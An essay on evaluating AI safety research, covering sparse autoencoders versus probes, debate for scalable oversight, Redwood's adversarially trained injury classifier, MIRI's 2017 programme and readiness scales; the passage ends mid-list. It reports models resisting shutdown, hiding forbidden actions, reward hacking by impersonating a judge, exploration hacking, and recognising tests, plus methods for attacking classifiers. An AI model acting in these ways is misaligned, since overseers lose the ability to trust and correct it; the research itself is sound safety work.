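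A baseline that is fair today may also stop working. Google DeepMind researchers often start by reading a model's written reasoning, and in one investigation this was enough to show that a model resisting shutdown was probably just confused by its instructions. In the 2025 discussion of the harmful-intent test, one researcher thought it plausible that such methods would not be enough for later models. There is now evidence for this concern, and it has affected Anthropic's plans.

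### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand models completely by breaking them into readable parts. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

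Lindsey's reasons have more to do with demand than with any method's failure. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it did these things, and they may not be able to learn this from its output.

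The update suggests that Anthropic finds interpretability more urgent than before but wants results sooner, so it isn't a reason to spend less on the field as a whole. Funders now have less reason to pay for larger general-purpose dictionaries in the hope that uses will follow, since both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from that approach. They have more reason to fund tools that can reveal reasoning a model doesn't state, provided that someone tests these tools on models whose secrets are already known to the testers.

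Independent groups also have more room to work on complete understanding, because two of the best-equipped teams now spend less time on it and an outside group is less likely to duplicate their work. That is a reason for a few well-chosen projects with early tests. It isn't evidence for or against complete understanding being possible, and an outside group would have less access to the most capable models.

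### When someone could have run the test

A rough comparison of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with other methods was possible as early as October 2023. That year, participants in the MATS research training programme compared several ways of finding directions for a concept, including linear probes, on a dataset of pleasant and unpleasant situations. One participant later said they left SAEs out because other researchers were only just discovering them. Adding SAEs would have been a small job.

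Supporters of SAEs could reasonably have dismissed a negative result at that stage by saying that the available SAEs were for small models and that larger dictionaries would do better. Anthropic would probably still have trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and should have, because nobody knew whether a large model contained readable features for deception or security holes. The test would have been more informative if researchers had repeated it with each larger dictionary. If the gap between sparse probes and linear probes had shrunk, that would have been a good reason to continue scaling. A constant gap would have suggested that lower reconstruction error was not making SAEs more useful.

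The version that Google DeepMind eventually ran became possible in the summer of 2024, when the company released Gemma Scope. That version needed fewer than 9,000 prompts and activations from one layer of a fairly small model, which is much less work than training the SAEs. Anthropic and OpenAI could have done something similar earlier with their own dictionaries.

Google DeepMind says it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and, in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, learned little about whether SAEs could make activations readable in general. It thinks it would have progressed much faster if it had used practical tasks. Eight people wrote the March 2025 post. If each had spent half of 2024 improving reconstruction, an early test could have redirected up to four person-years of skilled work in that team alone. This is a rough guess, since some of that work had other benefits and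 the team might have wanted several negative results before changing course. Other groups were improving the same scores, so the total for the field was probably several times larger.

An early test could also have done harm if people had used it to judge everything SAEs might do. It would have justified no longer expecting SAEs to beat a probe at detecting a concept that people can already name and label, but it would not have measured how useful SAEs are for finding hidden goals or flaws in datasets.

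The test's most valuable result may have been the performance of its baseline, linear probes. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probes worked on unfamiliar jailbreaks, and suggested using them as low-compute monitors for advanced models. Google had probes in Gemini by January 2026. If the team had compared probes with sparse autoencoders as soon as Gemma Scope was available, it could have started on those monitors about half a year earlier.

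## Debate: an idea that waited for capable models

Researchers could have compared sparse autoencoders with probes earlier than they did. Debate, an older proposal, was much harder to test early because no language model could yet argue well. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a model to argue against a copy of itself, so that people could supervise it even when its answers are too complicated for them to check.

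Both debaters see a question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which of them gave more true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss. Neither has to defend a false answer, and they may agree. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use the model's first answer.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a lying debater will usually lose to an opponent who shows the judge what is wrong, and training should favour honesty even on questions the judge could not answer alone. Irving and colleagues thought only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

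### How a short debate can settle a long question

The theoretical case for debate was an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge alone can answer only questions that are quick to work out. A judge who checks one model's answer can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, as in a sudoku. Each further round of argument lets the judge settle harder questions. With enough rounds, a judge with limited time can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

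Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her claim, and says that 15 are below 50 and 11 are above. Bob knows the second figure is wrong and challenges it, so Alice has to split that range too. After at most seven splits they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 91, and the judge only has to notice that 91 is 7 × 13. The same debate about the primes up to a billion would take at most 30 splits.

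The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes. Bob must always know which half contains the error.

In 2018 the team could only test the game without language, so it used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise a digit from six of its pixels, chosen at random, and was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, and the judge picked the correct digit 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. When it could change its answer, the judge's accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%.

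This was encouraging, but the players could not lie about a pixel, and a search algorithm with full access to the judge chose their moves. The result was therefore weak evidence about debates in words, where a liar can be vague or misquote.

### People in place of models

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggested using human debaters "rather than waiting for ML to catch up". An expert would play the capable model and a layperson would judge. In one of their informal trials, on a question in theoretical computer science, even a layperson who was present for the debate believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert hadn't realised.

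An OpenAI team took up the idea in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

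The team first planned to show transcripts to large numbers of online workers and compare their accuracy with baselines. It switched to the 90% target partly because that was much quicker to measure. A few clear failures are enough to show that a set of rules can't meet such a high standard, so the team could change the rules and try again.

At first, liars dodged questions and steered the debate away from their weak points, so the team made each round focus on one disputed claim. Liars then exploited ambiguity. For example, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it, and a liar would choose whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. To counter this, the team let debaters cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent, which couldn't know how the argument would later develop. With human debaters, the team had to approximate this by asking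 them to backtrack in good faith.

The next problem had no such fix. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. In their simplest example, both debaters know that a very large number is not prime. The dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which.

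Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the two sides' arguments look so different. Debates about physics were a bigger problem, because a dishonest debater could choose a sub-claim that sounded relevant and had about an even chance of being true, argue for it as an honest person would, and repeat this many times. The honest debater could then say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Distrusting long arguments doesn't help, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step.

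Theorists had warned that good play might require more computation than real debaters have. The experiments showed that people could turn this limitation into a general method of lying. Barnes and Christiano concluded that machine-learning experiments or theory would probably be better than human experiments for studying the next question, which was whether developers can trust what models learn from data without checking every step.

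Human debates were a good way to test the idea without a prototype. They needed a few researchers, some contractors and a web interface, and in about 18 months they exposed a flaw that would have been much harder to diagnose in a half-working AI system. The team had also defined failure in advance as finding a question and a dishonest strategy that reliably wins. Such a failure is better evidence about AI debates than a success would have been, because a more capable model could presumably use any trick that a person can find. Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that rules good enough to defeat every human liar might still not work against a superhuman one.

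### The first model debaters

By 2023 language models could take part in debates. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) gave debaters a story that the judge couldn't read, so that greater knowledge stood in for greater intelligence. Its baseline was consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the text from the judge. The baseline shown for this paper in the table is a judge who answers with neither the text nor a debate.

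| Test | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy after debate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% (consultancy) |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Language models | 76% | 48% (no help) |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | People | 88% | 60% (no help) |

GPT-4 was still a poor debater. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges gave it 1.6 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, while human debaters got 2.5. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, which helps explain why its consultancy score was so high. Khan and colleagues got better results after selecting for more persuasive debaters.

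Debate looks good when the text is hidden from the judge partly because debaters can quote the passage that settles the question. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks where the judge had all the information but was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. But on tasks without hidden information, debate had mixed results against a judge who answered the question directly. The comparison with direct answering matters more, because a consultant who has to defend a false answer half the time is easy to beat.

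### A safety case as a list of unfinished work

These experiments used different baselines and tasks, and nobody could say how much they contributed to making a model safe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AISI started from the safety goal instead. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The team imagined an AI agent that does alignment research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results, and worked out what would have to be true for debate training to prevent this.

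The argument has four main claims. The table gives a rough division of the work that each still needs.

| Claim | Work for theorists | Work for experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | Guarantees that training explores all the important strategies | Training runs |
| A good debater is mostly honest | Rules that defeat obfuscated arguments | Tests of how well people judge debates |
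| The agent stays honest in use | Conditions under which continued training keeps it honest | Tests of whether honesty lasts on new tasks |
| The setting can tolerate some errors | Bounds on how often errors occur | Security tests and estimates of the harm from one mistake |

The first row includes a worry called exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids certain strategies during training, so they are never rewarded. The last row limits what the argument covers. A blog version of the sketch restricts the argument to internal use of a system that is not extremely superhuman, where a few mistakes would be acceptable.

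A list like this works as a readiness test because an idea can be ready on one claim and not on another. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau of AISI said the aim is to turn each assumption into a crisp theoretical statement or a clean evaluation that many people can work on at once. A funder can then ask which claim a project would address. The list also makes it harder to mistake progress on one claim for progress on all four, though it doesn't help if nobody thought to include a necessary claim.

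### Training a model to debate

The best evidence on the first claim comes from Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the answers without seeing the answer key. In the baseline, the trained model plays Alice, who writes a solution and is rewarded with the share of the judge's eight votes that call it correct. In the debate version, the same model also plays Bob, who writes a critique before the judge votes and is rewarded with the remaining share.

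In the baseline, Alice soon learned reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her answers contained comments impersonating the judge or Bob. Her rewards rose as her accuracy fell. With Bob present, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained with the real answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that model.

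Two percentage points is a small gain, and avoiding the later decline matters more. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if they train for too long.

But the debates themselves fell short of the 2018 proposal's aims. When critiques had no length limit, Bob won almost every time by being verbose. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict the players. Even with limits of up to 150 words, Bob learned to quibble about wording, and against a weaker judge he invented quotations. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, and he improved only slowly.

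None of the tricks they describe is an obfuscated argument. That could mean the problem is rarer in trained models than in human debates, but I suspect models don't need to build elaborate false arguments while bluffing still works.

Solving mathematics problems with known answers is also a proxy task. Developers need debate most for work such as open-ended research, where persuasive nonsense may be harder to recognise.

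### Whether the winner is honest

On the second claim, theorists have made progress against obfuscated arguments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a prover breaks a claim into steps, as before, but an honest opponent no longer has to find the faulty step. The opponent, called the estimator, instead gives the probability that each step is correct. The prover then picks a step and argues that its probability is too high or too low.

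Suppose one step in a 100-step argument is wrong and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives every step a 99% chance of being right. Together, these estimates already imply that the argument probably contains an error. The prover can object that 99% is too low for a sound step, but it can win little because the estimate is off by only one percentage point. If the prover hides another flaw among 100 smaller steps in the next round, the estimate is off by at most one part in 10,000. To win more, the prover would have to know where the flaw is.

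Under this protocol, an honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion isn't overturned by small errors in the estimates. Some true claims may have no such argument. Researchers are still working on the rules, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents another protocol. A proof about the best way to play also doesn't show that training will find it, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of research on supervising stronger AI.

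In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They arranged for roughly half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy produced no improvement. The effect is real, but 57.6% is not far above chance and is far below the 90% that OpenAI's team wanted in 2019. Accuracy was higher in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where debates about COVID-19 raised it from 63.2% to 70.1%.

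Carro and colleagues got mixed results with weaker AI judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles, and debate helped the judge in three. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before starting an expensive training run.

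Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the Google DeepMind experiment, a rebuttal helped only when the judge was especially weak. The complexity argument gets its power from many rounds, so the experiments so far support using a critic much more than holding long debates.

Elasky and colleagues state that they tested only a narrow prerequisite of the safety case. This is a good use of the sketch because readers can see which claim the result bears on. None of these experiments provides much evidence for or against the third or fourth claim. Debate is therefore ready for more training runs and larger studies of human judges, but a company could not yet use it as its main reason for trusting an AI researcher.

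### Could the work have started sooner?

Debates between AIs had to wait mostly because models were too weak. Even GPT-4's debates were no more useful to judges than its consultancies, so a team that tried the same thing in 2020 would probably have learned more about its models' limits than about debate.

The human half of the 2023 experiment needed no language model. OpenAI's team had tried something similar in 2019, with debaters who could read a whole text and judges who saw only quotations. It moved to physics because it wanted judges to face unfamiliar concepts, a harder test. Someone else could have completed the text experiment in 2020 or 2021 and perhaps learned two or three years sooner that honest debaters can have an advantage. It might have taken a few attempts, since Kenton and colleagues note that the first such experiments, in 2022, used only one or two turns and did not significantly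 help judges.

Theorists didn't have to wait for capable models either. Four and a half years passed between the report on obfuscated arguments and prover-estimator debate. No one can predict how long a proof will take, but more people working on the problem might have shortened this delay. Christiano, for example, had turned to ELK by the end of 2021.

It is less clear that an earlier proof would have changed what engineers built. *alignment workshop 2023* (2023), a set of slides, shows that debate between AIs with a human judge was by then Anthropic's main project on supervising stronger models. In theory, a better protocol would have been useful to that team. But Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, a year after the proof appeared, still used a solution, a critique and sometimes a rebuttal. Its immediate problem was that the critic wrote too much. The lack of human experiments is easier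 to regret, because they would have cost little and people were already good enough at arguing.

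## Redwood's injury classifier and MIRI's 2017 research push: projects that were stopped

Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) assigned engineers to ideas early, the opposite risk from that taken by debate researchers, who may have waited too long. Both organisations later published accounts of how the work had fallen short. Buck Shlegeris worked on MIRI's programme and then co-founded Redwood.

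### A story generator that must not hurt anyone

Redwood's first project, which Paul Christiano proposed, began in mid-2021. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for continuing fan fiction without injuring any characters. One language model reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system rejects the sentence and the first model tries again.

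Redwood used injuries in fan fiction as a stand-in for catastrophic actions by a powerful AI, where a single failure could be too many. Ordinary training may not prevent such failures, because developers can't correct behaviour in situations that never come up in training. The team assumed that people can recognise a catastrophe when they examine it but can't examine everything a deployed system does. Injuries fit this assumption well, since most readers can spot one but nobody can write a formula for it. In one example that fooled the first classifier, a character tells the narrator to look at their hand, and the reader learns in the next sentence that it's their only one.

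The method was adversarial training, in which attackers search for inputs that a model gets wrong and developers add those inputs to the training data. After training a first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, the team ran three rounds of attacks:

1. Contractors wrote stories on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit any injury that scored below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
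2. GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. This added 4,904.

### What the training changed

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
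|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in random examples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless examples rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The classifier was already very reliable on ordinary stories before anyone attacked it, mostly because the team had set a very strict threshold. The final system rejected any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above 0.18%. Raters hardly noticed the difference in quality, preferring the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one 49.4% of the time. Such a strict threshold was practical because a story generator can always propose another sentence, but a chatbot that blocked a quarter of its users' harmless questions would not be much use.

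Two misses are also too few to show whether the training helped. The true miss rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3% of injuries, so training could have halved or doubled it without this test revealing the change. Detecting a halving reliably would have taken something like a million labelled examples. (ARC's research on estimating rare failures without sampling addresses the same difficulty.)

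The attack times are better evidence of improvement, though the improvement was modest. Ten more doublings would raise the time with the tool from 26 minutes to about 440 hours, but there was no reason to expect later doublings to be as easy as the first. Ziegler and colleagues also found that the final classifier caught most of the attacks that had worked on earlier versions, and that attacks that worked on the final classifier usually worked on the earlier versions too. The training had apparently fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

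### Redwood's correction

In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler (dmz) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team had fallen well short of its target and that its original blog post had been too positive. The team had wanted a system that, as far as it could tell, never described an injury. Random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training had not made them rarer.

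It hadn't eliminated the worst failures either. In about 40 minutes, a team member used the attack tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by irrelevant words about patrol vehicles. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass.

Redwood Research partly blamed its instructions to the contractors. It had asked them to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the injury, so they wrote borderline cases. A typical example only hints that somebody's throat was cut the day before. The classifier was therefore trained on few examples of plain, gruesome injuries in unusual wording. Redwood wished it had rewarded contractors for finding the most blatant failures.

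The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could reuse the same few tricks. Frequent updates would have forced them to find new ones. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these attacks.

The choice of task was a more basic mistake. The classifier could fail by not understanding a sentence. A larger model would have understood more sentences, but researchers would have learned little about alignment from that. The catastrophes that Redwood feared require skills such as hacking a data centre and feeding its operators false data. A model with those skills can avoid the catastrophe by not attempting it. Redwood thought it should have counted only vivid descriptions of injuries as failures and trained the story generator itself, so that a model would need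 some ability to fail.

Comparing the proxy with the real goal at the start could have revealed the problem with the task. The problem with the contractors' incentives was harder to foresee, but a small pilot would probably have exposed it. The team could also have checked the finished classifier against a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks. With the threshold at 50%, it rated more than 99% of them as harmless, even though most described injuries. The small model had barely learned from its adversarial examples, and the team discovered this only after publishing the paper.

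Redwood did not consider the project a clean negative result, because its own mistakes could explain the failure. It concluded that a team that makes many mistakes won't easily achieve robustness in a difficult setting, but that better execution on an easier task might still succeed. Some critics called the failure predictable, since machine-learning researchers had tried for nearly a decade to make classifiers robust, with little success. That record was a better reason to start with a small project than to not try at all.

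In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with Greenblatt recorded in 2025 and published in January 2026, Shlegeris says the team should have assumed that its first paper would go badly and started with a one-month project that had a tangible result. About six people worked on the classifier at first, more joined over the first six months, and four continued after that. By the time the paper appeared in May 2022, the team had spent at least five person-years on the project, not counting the contractors' time. A one-month trial with six people would have taken half a person-year.

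Shlegeris also says the overstatement came from pressure to look strong and competent, because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff. He now regrets this and thinks Redwood should have relied on a reputation for accuracy instead.

### MIRI adds engineers

Much less is known about MIRI's project. Before 2017, MIRI's research was mainly mathematical. For example, it studied how an AI can reason about the larger world it is part of. One result, logical induction, is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI could speed up this work only by hiring a rare kind of mathematician.

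*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) explained why MIRI now wanted programmers as well. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had developed new research directions with Benya Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to them. MIRI also had more money than before, and it was in a hurry because the pace of machine learning alarmed many of its staff.

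The most ambitious direction was to replace gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce errors. Gradient descent can produce a capable model that nobody understands. MIRI wanted an alternative that would be as broadly applicable but transparent from the start. It also wanted to make parts of an AI's thinking easy to follow, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had put into code. Its engineers tested the researchers' intuitions by writing software, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to formal logic.

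MIRI judged results by how much they reduced its researchers' confusion about alignment. Soares called this "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He acknowledged that the evidence for such progress was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. He said MIRI's staff had ideas about which short-term achievements would indicate progress, but he didn't list them. There is no public evidence that the programme got beyond an informal idea, the first of the five stages, before MIRI began hiring engineers for it.

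MIRI also decided to keep new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares worried that a better understanding of alignment might help others build more powerful AI. He also said researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to consider this risk before sharing an idea with colleagues. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Outside scientists would give MIRI less feedback, recruiting would be harder, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.

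### "Largely failed"

MIRI doubled its research team in the two years to December 2019, according to MIRI (2019). That month it described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others began exploring new approaches.

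| Subject | What MIRI made public | What MIRI did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Broad themes, and the use of Haskell | The algorithms, the code and the problems studied |
| Results | Progress was limited and too slow | Which experiments it ran and how they turned out |
| Measure of progress | Less confusion about alignment | The achievements it expected and when it expected them |
| Cost | Total spending slightly above $7.4 million in 2020 | How much of this went to the new directions |
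| Cause of failure | Three possibilities | The evidence for each |

MIRI's 2017 research push may have failed because of poor implementation, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the underlying theory. Another team might succeed with a similar project if MIRI's implementation was at fault, but should not build on the same theory if it was flawed. Soares was uncertain which explanation was right, and outsiders have no technical record to judge from.

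The new directions had been MIRI's largest focus for several years, so they probably cost at least a few million dollars. That could have been a reasonable price for learning that an alternative to gradient descent won't work, but the public record doesn't establish that it won't, and Soares and many colleagues still had some hope for the theory.

### Stopping without a rule

Neither organisation published a stopping rule before it began. Redwood at least had a target that it could clearly miss, and it admitted missing it about 14 months after starting, but a target doesn't determine when to stop. In late 2021 the team decided that the project had gone well, and split Redwood between more adversarial training and interpretability. Shlegeris now considers that judgement premature. In the September 2022 retrospective, Redwood still announced further work on adversarial training, using simpler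 tasks that a computer could check. By March 2023, outside observers believed that Redwood had largely cancelled that work.

A useful rule would have been to redesign the project if someone with the attack tool could still find a blatant injury within an hour. Redwood eventually ran nearly this test, and finding one took 40 minutes. The team could have run it soon after building the tool, before paying for thousands more borderline attacks.

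MIRI's new directions lasted more than three years. Soares reasoned that alignment research has a deadline, so a team moving too slowly should switch to something with a real chance of finishing in time. The principle is sound, but MIRI never said publicly how slow was too slow. In practice, the programme continued until its leaders lost hope, although Soares had written in 2018 that none of them expected the research to die soon.

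Secrecy probably made MIRI's 2017 research push harder to stop, because few outsiders knew enough to challenge the leaders' optimism. MIRI could have reduced this problem without publishing its methods, for instance by giving a trusted outsider a dated list of the demonstrations it expected and asking that person to report each year how many had succeeded.

Redwood's interpretability work shows how a measurement can help even without a formal rule. Redwood developed causal scrubbing, a way of scoring how well an explanation accounts for a network's behaviour. It then scored a variety of researchers' past explanations, with unimpressive results. By December 2022, about a year after starting, Shlegeris was much more pessimistic about the whole approach. Greenblatt had meanwhile tried to explain how small models choose between "is" and "was" and found a mass of overlapping rules. Redwood turned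 to problems where reading a model's internals might beat simpler methods. DeepMind changed its priorities for similar reasons in 2025.

Redwood also left more for others to use than MIRI did. It released its data, trained classifiers and attack tool, along with an account of its mistakes. MIRI published some unrelated theory during the same period, but almost nothing technical from the programme that failed. Its secrecy may have been sensible if the work could have led to more powerful AI, but it means another group could now spend years repeating the same failure.

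### Robust classifiers since then

Classifiers hardened against attackers became important a few years later. Anthropic developed constitutional classifiers, which try to catch jailbreaks and answers that a chatbot shouldn't give. The researcher Ethan Perez told Shlegeris that Redwood's work hadn't had much influence on them. Greenblatt thinks Redwood could perhaps have built something similar in 2022 or 2023, and that this might have been "a huge win".

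Shlegeris attributes the missed opportunity partly to Redwood's artificial definition of failure. In 2021 the team also thought of language models as systems that continue text or choose actions, since ChatGPT didn't exist yet. A question-answering system with a list of forbidden subjects would have given the team a more useful problem.

Greenblatt says the newer methods also rely much more on language models to generate attacks, and that developers seem to use less sophisticated tools than Redwood gave its contractors. His impression is that Anthropic's team found its simpler approach worked well enough, and that staff time limited the project more than contractor speed did. Redwood's tool roughly halved the time needed to create an attack, but that doesn't help much when something else is limiting the project.

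Redwood wanted to stop people from misusing chatbots and to prevent a model from causing a catastrophe of its own accord in some rare situation. Greenblatt said in 2025 that someone still needed to build a good general monitor for blatant safety violations by AIs, including one that is hard to jailbreak.

Redwood suspected that its classifier had learned to recognise attacks. There is a more worrying parallel in recent models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which apparently behaved well in tests because it recognised that they were tests. A model that can tell an artificial attack from a real situation could pass every round of adversarial training and still fail in use.

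## Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI: funding large programmes in stages

Redwood and MIRI assigned staff to unproven ideas without publishing a rule for when to stop. A funder with tens of millions to spend can build stopping points into a programme by paying for a small first stage and deciding about the next one later. To make that decision, it needs a way to judge how far the idea has developed. Two general tools for this come from space and defence research.

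### Technology readiness levels

Stan Sadin of NASA devised technology readiness levels in 1974 to judge whether a new component was mature enough to fly. NASA later extended the scale from seven levels to nine, and John Mankins, also of NASA, wrote the standard definitions in 1995. The US Department of Defense and the European Commission have since adopted versions of the scale. The table applies NASA's levels to the idea of a monitor that detects deception from a model's activations.

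| Levels | What the team must have | Equivalent for a deception monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Basic principles, then a defined application | An argument that deception leaves a trace, then a procedure for reading it |
| 3–4 | A proof of concept, then a component that works in the laboratory | Detection of a trigger that researchers planted |
| 5–6 | A component, then a prototype, that works in a relevant environment | Detection in a model that became deceptive on its own |
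| 7–9 | A prototype working in space, a finished system that has passed its tests, then successful missions | Routine monitoring of a deployed model |

The scale fits badly from level 5 upwards. NASA can test hardware on the ground in a vacuum and under the vibration of a launch, but nobody can test a monitor on a model that doesn't exist yet. A monitor meant for such a model may stay at level 4 however well engineers build it. The rating also depends on the task. Google's probes are at level 9 for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, but probing is no higher than level 4 for detecting spontaneous deception.

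In *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (2022), Alexander Lavin and colleagues adapted the scale to software that learns from data. They added a level 0 for work on first principles, put a review at each level, and expected projects to move back down when a review or a deployment exposed a problem. The Gemini probes fit this pattern well, since the team had to redesign them after they failed on long prompts. But the adapted scale still depends on a team eventually being able to observe the conditions its system will face.

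Neither scale measures how hard the remaining levels will be. An idea at level 2 may need one more year of work, or it may be impossible.

### The Heilmeier questions

George Heilmeier directed DARPA, the US military's agency for speculative research, from 1975 to 1977. He expected anyone proposing a programme to answer a short list of questions, which DARPA still uses. In paraphrase:

- What are you trying to do, without jargon?
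- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of that?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will succeed?
- Who cares, and what difference would success make?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost, and how long will it take?
- What are the midterm and final exams?

ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge would have done well on the first two questions and badly on the third, because ARC had no method it believed in. This was a reason to pay people to look for a method before paying anyone to build one, but not a reason to reject the project. There is no public answer to the last question for MIRI's 2017 programme, and a funder who insisted on one might have ended the programme sooner.

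The questions about cost and time are poorly suited to theoretical work, as the slow search for an answer to obfuscated arguments in debate showed. Requiring exams can also push researchers towards whatever they can already measure, such as detecting planted triggers. And a good writer can answer every question convincingly about an idea that is wrong. Readiness levels are harder to satisfy through good writing alone, because they require evidence that already exists.

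### The gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) borrowed much of its structure from DARPA. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began with a proposal by the programme's first director, David "davidad" Dalrymple. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) pointed out that ordinary safety tests can show that an AI system is unsafe, but a system that passes may still fail when users try something the testers didn't. He wanted a guarantee that covers every situation in a defined set.

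Suppose an AI system is to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. The proposed workflow, which Dalrymple calls a gatekeeper, would go roughly as follows:

1. Experts and AI systems write a world model, a mathematical description of how the grid behaves and what might disturb it. People review every change.
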